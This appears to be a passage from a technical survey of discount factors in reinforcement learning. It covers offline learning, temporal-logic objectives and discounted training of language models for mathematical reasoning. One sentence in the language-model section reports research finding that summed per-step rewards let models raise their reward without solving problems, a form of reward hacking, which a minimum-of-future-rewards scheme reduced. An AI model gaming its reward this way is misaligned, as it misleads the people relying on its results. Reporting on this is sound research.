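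They also trained simulated MuJoCo robots with the actor-critic algorithm TD3 and scored them by undiscounted return, using 20 random seeds per setting. With 200,000 steps of experience, discounts around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower discounts generally did better, and for the Ant robot the best value at 100,000 steps was 0.8. However, TD3 updates its networks while it collects data, so a shorter run also means fewer updates, and we can't tell from these results whether the shortage of data or the shortage of training favored lower discounts.

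### Uneven regularization

*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for learners that estimate transition probabilities, the penalty has a drawback when some actions appear in the data much more often than others.

Suppose the planner keeps the task's discount γ but assumes that, with probability ε, the next state comes from a distribution that is the same for every state and action. This possibility adds the same constant to every action's value, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The original future value is multiplied by 1−ε. Planning with the altered transitions therefore gives the same optimal policy as planning with the original ones at the lower discount (1−ε)·γ.

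Mixing a fixed distribution into the estimates is equivalent to adding invented observations to the data. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one invented observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 100 real observations gets 10 invented ones and an action with 2 gets 0.2. A sensible correction would have more influence where data are scarce. Adding five invented observations to each action would give them a weight of 5% for the action with 100 real observations and 71% for the action with 2.

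In three small tasks with somewhat uneven data, adding the same number of invented observations to every action gave better policies than lowering the discount. Rathnam and colleagues derived a formula that sets the strength of regularization separately for each state and action, and it did about as well or better without tuning. In a simulation of cancer treatment, lowering the discount and adding the same number of observations everywhere performed similarly, and the formula came close to the best result of either.

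The theorem assumes a task discount below 1. At γ = 1, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best, because episodes may differ in length. The version that carries over to undiscounted tasks ends the episode instead of moving to the invented next state, which is the familiar interpretation of discounting as a chance of stopping at each step.

A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), extends the result to learners that don't estimate transitions. For these learners, lowering the discount changes the policy in the same way as averaging each future value with a constant, which pulls the values of different actions together. But adjusting the strength of regularization separately for each state and action worked worse here than using a single global value, so the uneven penalty does not yet have as good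 a fix as it does for learners that estimate transitions.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded behaviour and cannot test its estimates by acting. If the network overestimates the value of an action that is rare in the data, no new experience corrects the error. Most offline algorithms therefore include some form of pessimism about unfamiliar actions.

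Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a lower discount still helps such algorithms. They trained TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, on 50 medium-quality paths with up to 100 fragments of random behaviour added. The table gives scores averaged over three seeds and normalised to run roughly from 0 to 100.

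| Robot | Random fragments added | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

For Walker2d and Hopper, the lower discount prevented a collapse when the data were noisy. With clean data it lowered Walker2d's score by almost 10 points, and it made little difference to HalfCheetah. The random fragments enlarged the data set, so data quality mattered as well as quantity. When Hu and colleagues instead increased the number of medium-quality paths and kept the number of noisy ones at 100, the best discount rose.

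A lower discount can also be the only source of pessimism. Hu and colleagues consider a planner that plans for the worst case among a set of possible models. In each model, the agent has a probability ε at every step of jumping to a state drawn from some unknown distribution. The worst distribution always sends the agent to the state with the lowest value, whatever it has just done. This adds the same constant to the value of every action, so the worst-case planner chooses the same policy as a planner with discount (1−ε)·γ.

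Hu and colleagues trained SAC, an algorithm designed for agents that collect their own data, with an ensemble of value networks on simulated robot-hand tasks. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score for manipulating a pen from 3.6 to 97.1, but both discounts scored below 1 on an object-moving task. The researchers say that lowering the discount is too coarse a form of pessimism to match the best offline algorithms, because one number affects all states and actions.

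### When low discounts fail for another reason

These accounts suggest that a lower discount makes learning easier. But van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, found a task where a lower discount makes learning harder, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy.

An agent moved along a chain of 50 states with a good exit at the left end and a bad one at the right. Moving left was optimal in every state at every discount. The learner computed values from features that each covered several neighbouring states. It updated every state and action in repeated sweeps, so limited data and poor exploration did not affect the results. Final performance dropped sharply below some discount, and this threshold was higher when the features were wider. When the learner used a separate value for each state,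 every discount worked well.

Van Seijen and colleagues found evidence against the usual explanation for why low discounts perform poorly, which is that they make the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, too small. When they multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, performance hardly changed. They then added 100 to every value, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again saw no significant change.

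Their own hypothesis is that the gaps differ too much in size between states. In a deterministic version of the chain whose only reward is 1 at the left exit, the gap at distance d is γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1). Moving 40 steps further from the exit shrinks the gap by a factor of 1.5 at γ = 0.99, 68 at γ = 0.9 and about a trillion at γ = 0.5. A learner that minimises the average squared error may spread its errors fairly evenly over the states, so an error that is harmless near the exit can reverse the ranking of the actions far from it.

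The proposed remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. The method stores

f(Q) = c·ln(Q + γ^k) + d,

where c and d here only scale and shift the result, and converts it back when it needs Q. Ignoring the small term γ^k, the gap in the chain becomes 2c·ln(1/γ) at every distance. The term γ^k keeps the logarithm finite when Q is 0. It also sets a limit of roughly k steps on how far away a reward can be and still produce a clear difference between actions.

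Random outcomes require a correction, because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. If a target is 1 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, its average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The method therefore first averages the targets on the ordinary scale, using one step size, then moves the stored logarithm towards the logarithm of that average, using another. Negative rewards have no logarithm, so the learner keeps one value function for gains and another for the size of losses, and subtracts the second from the first to choose actions. With a table of values, the method converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning if the first step size shrinks to zero and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions.

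On the chain, the new method removed the failure at low discounts. The researchers also added it to DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, and tuned both the original and logarithmic versions on six Atari games. The original worked best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at γ = 0.96. With that discount, the logarithmic version performed strongly across 55 games. Discounts of 0.1 and 0.5 still did not help, perhaps because the other settings suited a discount near 0.99.

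The same paper describes a case where a low discount gives a better policy even with exact optimisation. An agent has 12 moves to collect a small reward nearby and a large one further away. With a high discount, the optimal policy for the endless version of the task collects the large reward first and runs out of time. With a low discount, the policy takes the small reward on the way and collects both. The agent can't observe the time left. If it could, and if it trained on the 12-step total, it would need no discount.

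### What happens with more data

If a lower discount helps by reducing overfitting to a small sample, the benefit should vanish as data accumulate. This follows directly from Jiang and colleagues' bound. In Hu and colleagues' analysis of pessimism, the right value of ε shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so the best discount again approaches the task's own. Both predictions require data that cover the states and actions a good policy needs, so even a million recordings of the same narrow behaviour would not be enough. The penalty in Amit and colleagues' identity doesn't shrink with more data, so if a designer leaves the lowered γ unchanged, eventually only its systematic error remains.

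In Petrik and Scherrer's account, a lower discount can help indefinitely because a fixed list of Tetris board features can't represent the true values, no matter how many games are played. A lower discount can also help indefinitely when the task has a hidden time limit. The action-gap account doesn't depend on a shortage of data either, but it predicts that low discounts do lasting harm.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports more than one of these explanations. In Nguyen and colleagues' deep Q-learning experiments, adding a constant to every reward changed the best discount even though the number of training steps stayed the same, so the amount of data alone cannot determine the best discount. The constant changes the size of the values and therefore the effect of a penalty on their squares.

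Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agents trained on far more experience than the learners in the small-data experiments and did best at a much higher discount, as the overfitting account predicts. But the comparison is an imperfect test of that account, because PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so a longer run does not reduce the noise within a batch.

Che and colleagues' Atari system uses separate horizons for learning and acting, and it scored higher when some of its networks trained at lower discounts. Some of the benefit of a low discount therefore comes from easier learning, and an agent can get that part without acting on the shorter horizon.

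## Goals written in temporal logic

A designer can also specify a task without rewards, by writing a formula for what must happen. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to verify computer systems, has formulas that are true or false of a whole infinite sequence of states. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), it has operators for time, including F for "eventually" and G for "always". If a is true whenever the agent is at place A, and b whenever it is at place B, then:

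- F a ∧ G ¬b means "eventually reach A and never enter B".
- G F a means "visit A again and again", because at every moment another visit to A still lies ahead.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write familiar control tasks as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole is `G up`, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is `F G up`.

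The specification is the probability that the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula, with no discount for delay.

### From a formula to a reward

The standard reduction first turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state according to what is true at each step. For "visit A infinitely often and never enter B", two states are enough, "safe" and "trap". Entering B moves the automaton to "trap" permanently. Each visit to A while the automaton is in "safe" triggers an accepting transition. The agent satisfies the formula exactly when accepting transitions occur infinitely often, which is called the Büchi condition.

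The learner then runs the automaton alongside the environment and treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as one state. This gives the policy the memory it needs, such as whether the agent has already visited A. The combined task can be much larger than the original. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a robot that checks on a baby and returns to its charger needs a 47-state automaton, which turns a 20-cell grid into a task with 940 states.

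Some formulas require the agent to guess about the future. For F G a, "eventually stay at A for good", the agent chooses when to declare that it will stay. If it later leaves A, the automaton moves to the "trap" state.

The last step is to reward accepting transitions. The obvious choice is to give each one a reward of 1 and all other transitions 0, with an ordinary discount γ.

### Frequent visits and certain visits

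*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example in which this choice fails. To satisfy the formula, an agent must keep visiting accepting states, and it can take one of two routes. Route 1 always leads to a loop that passes an accepting state every second step. Route 2 leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Route 1 therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1, and route 2 with probability α.

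Counting from arrival, route 1 has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ²) and route 2 has an expected return of α/(1−γ), so the learner prefers route 2, the risky one, whenever α > 1/(1+γ). The paper gives the condition as α > 1/2 for every γ, but this is exact only in the limit as γ approaches 1. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the returns are 50.3 and 60, so the learner accepts a 40% chance of failure for the chance to collect rewards twice as often.

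A longer horizon doesn't fix this behaviour, although Voloshin and colleagues call it myopic. With α = 0.6, the learner chooses correctly when γ is below 2/3 and wrongly at every γ from 2/3 up to 1. Ranking the policies by average reward gives the same wrong choice, because the correct policy earns 0.5 per step and the other earns an expected 0.6. The fault is in the reward, which depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, while satisfying the formula requires only that the visits never stop. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had used a similar example to show that a reward scheme from 2014 could miss a policy certain to succeed.

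For "eventually reach A", every step after success is accepting, so success after d steps is worth γ^d/(1−γ). Discounting can therefore favour a quick route over a more reliable one, as with the 5-step and 17-step routes. In this case, raising γ far enough does help.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

Hahn and colleagues fix the reward by adding a terminal state. Each accepting transition leads to this state with probability 1−ζ; otherwise the task continues as before. The agent maximises the undiscounted probability of reaching the terminal state. If accepting transitions never stop, the agent reaches it with probability 1, however rare they are. If they stop after k, the probability is 1−ζ^k, which is at most k·(1−ζ), so it goes to 0 as ζ approaches 1.

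Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, every optimal policy of the modified task also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. ζ is large enough if (1−ζ)·f < δ, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into states it will never leave, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. With f = 10 and δ = 0.05, any ζ above 0.995 works. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities usually doesn't know f or δ either.

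If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but a learner may be unable to distinguish that policy from one that eventually fails. With ζ = 0.5, a route that fails after 20 accepting transitions still reaches the terminal state with probability 0.999999. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning on a choice between a chain full of accepting transitions that ends in failure and a chain that has none until it succeeds. At low ζ, the learner assigned both chains the same value and mixed them, so it succeeded 50% of the time. The success rate rose to 100% at higher ζ.

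A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent makes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions before it reaches the terminal state. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the original method therefore needs long episodes. They propose a form of reward shaping that gives rewards earlier, and show that it is equivalent to a discounted objective with a biased discount.

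Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In an accepting state, the reward is 1−γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. They prove that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as both discount factors approach 1, provided that (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) approaches 0. Once the discount factors and this ratio are close enough to their limits, the optimal policy maximises that probability.

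The condition on the ratio is essential. If both discounts are 0.99, the safe loop in the two-route example is worth only 0.503, and the agent again prefers the risky route. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, the safe loop is worth 0.999. But if the loop reached an accepting state only once every 1,000 steps, it would be worth 0.50, and the agent would take the 60% gamble. Tasks with long gaps between visits to accepting states need a γ still closer to 1.

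Voloshin and colleagues simplify this by discounting only at accepting states. A run that visits accepting states k times then has return (1−γ^k)/(1−γ). This is Hahn and colleagues' probability 1−ζ^k with ζ = γ, up to a constant factor, so the two methods rank policies the same way.

| Reward scheme | Route 1 (certain) | Route 2 (60%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single discount, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 60 | Route 2 |
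| Terminal state, any ζ below 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Route 1 |
| Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.6 | Route 1 |
| Discount of 0.99 at accepting states only | 100 | 60 | Route 1 |

Voloshin and colleagues also bound the loss from using a fixed discount. The policy that is optimal under discount γ has a success probability at most 2·ln(1/γ)·O below the highest achievable, where O is the largest expected number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes in runs that fail. If O = 5, the loss is at most 10 percentage points at γ = 0.99 and 1 point at 0.999. If some policy averages 1,000 such visits in runs that fail, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point requires γ above 0.999995. With infinitely many possible policies, O can be infinite, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

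### When one discount equals 1

A discount of exactly 1 outside accepting states makes the Bellman equations ambiguous again, as in the wait-or-finish task. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. One action leads to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state, and both of these states repeat forever. The accepting state's equation, V = 1−γ_B + γ_B·V, has the single solution 1. The rejecting state's equation is V = V, which any value satisfies. If the learner's estimate for the rejecting state is 2, it never changes, and the learner chooses the action that leads there.

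Xuan and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, the solution is unique and correct if γ is below 1. At γ = 1, it is unique if the learner fixes the value at 0 in every set of states that the agent can never leave and contains no accepting state. Some of these states, such as "trap", can be identified in advance from the automaton. A physical dead end in an unknown environment is harder to recognise.

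### Average reward with a memory

Average reward can express these goals if the reward depends on more than the current move. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that rewards for individual moves are not enough, using the goal "visit the petrol station exactly once". Whatever those rewards are, a car that visits once and then parks forever has the same long-run average as a car that parks from the start, because a single trip doesn't affect the average.

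Their solution is a reward machine, which has its own internal state. For the petrol station, it counts visits and gives 1 point per step only while the count is one. The general version records every transition the agent has seen and identifies which loops would satisfy the formula. It then gives 1 point for every step the agent takes along a chosen one of these loops, whether or not the step is accepting. The averages in the two-route example are therefore 1 and 0.6, which ranks the routes correctly.

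This translation can be done without knowing the transition probabilities. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best success probability. The drawback is that the size of the general machine grows exponentially.

Le and colleagues maximise the average reward by solving a sequence of discounted problems with γ = 1−1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each solution must be within 1/k of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many attempts fail. They then use Blackwell's theorem to prove that every policy in the sequence is optimal from some k onwards. The proof does not show how to tell when the learner has reached that point.

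### What finite data cannot guarantee

Yang and colleagues show why such a stopping rule is unattainable. Suppose an agent must eventually reach a goal and has two actions. On each attempt, one action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent succeeds with probability 1 if it always chooses the right action and with probability 0 if it always chooses the wrong one. Until it has seen a rare move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which action is which.

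Any learner needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1−p) samples to be right with probability 1−δ. For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 samples at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL formula whose truth is not always settled within some fixed number of steps, such as "eventually reach A" or "never enter B". For formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "reach A within 100 steps", they prove that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a finite sample.

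A better discount factor can't remove this limit. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, even the right action has a discounted value of only about 0.0001, so a learner that picks the trap is still almost optimal by the discounted measure. Discounted learning has finite-sample guarantees partly because successes that far away add almost nothing to the discounted value.

Despite the theorem, a guarantee is possible if the designer knows a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the number of samples that Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

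### Discounting the formula itself

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, avoid the impossibility result by changing the goal. In their logic, a run can satisfy a formula to a degree between 0 and 1. "Eventually a" is worth λ^n if a first becomes true at step n. "Always not b" is worth 1−λ^m if b first becomes true at step m, and 1 if it never does. Two formulas joined by "and" are worth the lower of their two values. For every λ below 1, a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy from finite data.

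The price is that early success and late failure both earn credit. Consider "eventually reach A and never enter B" for two runs.

| Run | Satisfies the original formula | Value at λ = 0.99 | Value at λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches A at step 10, never enters B | Yes | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| Reaches A at step 5, enters B at step 400 | No | 0.951 | 0.330 |

At λ = 0.99, the run that breaks the safety rule scores higher. Discounting also changes the meaning of "visit A again and again", because runs with shorter gaps between visits score higher. These changes are reasonable if the designer wants prompt service and tolerates late failures. If the safety rule must never be broken, the discounted formula is only a training objective, and the designer should still judge the policy by the original formula.

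The operators in a formula can also have different discounts. Alur and colleagues show that an optimal policy may then need unlimited memory. If all the discounts are equal, finite memory is enough, and a reward machine turns the formula into an ordinary discounted sum.

### Discounts in use

| Method | Discount or parameter in experiments | Episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues, test with two chains | ζ up to 0.9999 | 80 steps |
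| Bozkurt and colleagues | 0.99 at accepting states, 0.99999 elsewhere | 100 or 1,000 steps |
| Voloshin and colleagues, Q-learning | 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999 at accepting states, 1 elsewhere | 20 to 100 steps |

In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' grids, the shortest route to safety carried a 20% risk of entering a forbidden cell. After 100,000 episodes, their robot had learned a longer route that almost surely avoided that cell. Voloshin and colleagues did not measure success probabilities, which is difficult in continuous environments, but they report that their agents visibly accomplished the tasks. Their learner also reused each recorded step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states, which sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator.

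Recent papers differ on whether to discount. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL instructions, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) both define the learning problem with a γ strictly between 0 and 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead uses average reward for tasks that never end.

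*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* instead uses a version of LTL for finite sequences, with a single reward at the end of the episode. With a fixed time limit, this avoids Yang and colleagues' impossibility result. But Alur and colleagues point out that "again and again" and "eventually always" lose their usual meanings on a finite sequence, where both require only that the property hold at the last step. A designer who wants regular visits must then write the interval into the formula, for example "visit A at least once in every 100 steps".

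## Language models, where training usually leaves out the discount

Training a language model to solve problems resembles a temporal-logic task with a time limit, because the episode has a bounded length and the only reward comes at the end. Most designers train these models with γ = 1.

### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this as a decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to that text to form the next state. The model is the policy, and the episode ends when it produces an end-of-answer marker or reaches a maximum length.

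For mathematics and programming problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. All earlier tokens get a reward of 0, so the expected undiscounted return is the probability of a correct answer, which is also how the designer judges the finished model.

Yang and colleagues' survey reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and that researchers rarely explore other values. Lee and Ryu point out that most convergence guarantees for policy gradients assume γ below 1, so the guarantees don't cover this practice.

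### Why γ = 1 causes less trouble here

The state contains the whole text so far, so the model can never return to an earlier state. Even if it repeats the same sentence, it is in a new state each time, and the maximum length eventually ends the episode. Endless loops, which cause problems in other undiscounted tasks, are therefore impossible under any policy.

The noise is also limited, because the variance of a single reward of 0 or 1 doesn't grow with the length of the answer. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards add up over the episode.

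Many designers also avoid a critic altogether. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the answer receives this same advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each token in a wrong answer has −0.58. GRPO otherwise limits its updates in the same way as PPO.

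GRPO uses observed rewards instead of a learned value function, so it has no chain of estimates in which errors can build up. But it doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from those that didn't, so a good step in a wrong answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that followed it. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the group provides no training signal.

Training without a discount can still treat long and short answers differently. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 4,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones.

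The case for γ = 1 is also weaker when the model earns rewards for individual reasoning steps. The undiscounted return then adds up the step rewards, and a model may be able to raise that sum without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues found this summing to be a main cause of this kind of reward hacking, and that using the minimum of the future rewards instead substantially reduced it.

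### Critics on long answers

PPO uses a critic, which can ruin training on long answers even at γ = 1. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, its answers soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

Yuan and colleagues found two causes. Designers usually start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. The copy tends to score unfinished answers lower, so its predictions rise as an answer gets longer. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) counts each rise as a sign that the latest token was better than expected. The resulting error was largest for early tokens, and they blame it for the shrinking answers.

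The second cause is GAE's other parameter, λ, which reduces the weight of later residuals even when γ = 1. At the usual λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006 in the target for a token 100 steps earlier. The critic is therefore trained almost entirely on its own later predictions, which are wrong at the start of training.

VC-PPO makes two changes. It first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy, before training the policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic, so it learns directly from the final reward, while the policy keeps λ = 0.95.

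With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO raised the AIME score to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The policy still benefited from a λ slightly below 1. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score was 41.3% when the policy's λ was 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Noise in the policy updates therefore still matters, but lowering λ can reduce it without discounting the objective.

Yuan and colleagues argue that using a different λ for the critic than for the policy adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the critic predicts. This is true when the critic serves only as a baseline, but when the policy's λ is below 1, a wrong critic still biases the policy's advantage estimates.

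Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on this method and made λ depend on the length of the answer. For an answer of l tokens, the policy uses

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l).

VAPO sets the policy's GAE parameter λ according to response length, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The VAPO paper also removes each of its changes to PPO in turn to measure the effect on the AIME 2024 score. All the PPO and VAPO runs in its results table used γ = 1.

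| Method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO with equal weight per answer instead of per token | 53 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

DAPO, a method related to GRPO that has no critic, scored 50%.

In a 10,000-token answer, the length-dependent λ extends the range of the advantage estimate to about 500 tokens, from about 20 at λ = 0.95. The final reward still has almost no direct effect on the early tokens, because its weight in the first token's advantage is about e^(−20), or 2 × 10⁻⁹, for any long answer. Early tokens still depend on the critic's predictions, so it matters that the critic learns from the undiscounted reward.

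These experiments show that a critic can work on long answers without a discount, but they did not vary γ, so we can't tell from them whether a discount would also have helped.

### How a slight discount trades accuracy for length

A discount can also serve as a way to shorten answers. Ayoub and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when γ is slightly below 1. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, L the average length of the correct answers, and ε = 1−γ. A correct answer of τ tokens has a discounted return of (1−ε)^(τ−1), which is about 1 − ε(τ−1) when ε is small. The policy's expected return is therefore

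J_γ = p·(1 − ε(L−1)) + remainder.

If answers can have at most H tokens, the remainder is no larger than (H−1)(H−2)·ε²/2.

When ε is small enough, any difference in p outweighs the length term, so length matters only when two policies are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues use this to prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. The theorem also applies to a restricted set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent, as long as the set contains a Blackwell-optimal policy.

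How close to 1 is close enough depends on the policies. Suppose policy A is right 90% of the time and always uses 400 tokens, while policy B is right 88% of the time and always uses 200. They have the same discounted return when 0.9·γ^399 = 0.88·γ^199, so the threshold is

γ = (0.88/0.9)^(1/200) ≈ 0.999888.

| γ | Return of A (90%, 400 tokens) | Return of B (88%, 200 tokens) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
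| 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.119 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.604 | 0.721 | B |
| 0.9998 | 0.831 | 0.846 | B |
| 0.9999 | 0.865 | 0.863 | A |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | A |

The effective horizon must therefore exceed about 8,900 tokens to preserve a two-point advantage in accuracy, although neither answer is longer than 400 tokens. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots, a 10-token guess that is right 30% of the time would beat policy A's careful reasoning, with a return of 0.27 compared with 0.016.

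The approximation works only when γ is very close to 1. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and γ = 0.9999, the bound on the remainder is 0.084, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between A and B. At γ = 0.99999, the bound is 0.0008.

Ayoub and colleagues also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's general bound on the Blackwell discount factor, but it has no practical use for choosing γ here because it depends on the number of states, and every possible partial answer is a separate state. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion two-token answers.

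A small penalty per token treats wrong answers differently from a discount, although the two have been described as equivalent. A discount leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so a long wrong answer gets the same return as a short one, while a per-token penalty gives the long one a lower return. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem if it uses 2,000 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, trying has an expected return of about 0.008, which is more than the 0 from giving up. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying has an expected return of −0.19, so the model should give up immediately.

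### Training with a discount in practice

Ayoub and colleagues trained models with GRPO and the reward

R = γ^K · (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting),

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning part of the answer. They did not discount the formatting reward or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

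This reward gives every token in an answer the same factor, γ^K. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the method therefore follows the true gradient of the discounted objective, including the factor γ^t that most actor-critic code leaves out.

Discounting can make a model stop reasoning altogether, so Ayoub and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which they updated at regular intervals. Models trained with discounting write less, so the researchers adjusted the number of answers per question where necessary to keep the number of training tokens similar for both methods.

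The table shows averages over three training runs, with ten evaluations of each trained model. MATH is a harder set of competition problems.

| Test and model | Accuracy without discount (%) | Accuracy with discount (%) | Change in mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | −22% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | −13% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | −22% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | −22% |

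Two larger models gave similar results on four other mathematics tests. Answers became 33% to 43% shorter for Phi-4 and 14% to 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy rose or stayed about the same on most tests, but Phi-4 lost 1.2 points on a set of olympiad problems. Its largest gain, from 51% to 61%, was on AMC 2023, a test so small that a few problems can change the score considerably.

Ayoub and colleagues first tuned the other settings for undiscounted training and then tried several values of γ. They reported the run with the shortest answers among those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted model's accuracy on the training problems. The results therefore show that a suitable discount existed for each model and data set, not that any particular value is safe. The paper's text doesn't give the selected values.

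In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors consistently shortened answers but could also reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the lowest γ that preserves undiscounted training accuracy.

GRPO's rescaling complicates this search. Suppose all four answers to an easy question are correct and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. Without a discount they have equal rewards, so they produce no update. At γ = 0.9999 their correctness rewards are 0.990, 0.980, 0.970 and 0.961. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns these into advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

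These advantages are about as large as those that separate correct answers from wrong ones, and moving γ closer to 1 barely changes them. On easy questions, the pressure to be brief can therefore be strong even when the discounted objective hardly depends on length. The Dr. GRPO variant avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation. It also removes the averaging that gives tokens in long answers less weight.

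### Whether to raise γ during training

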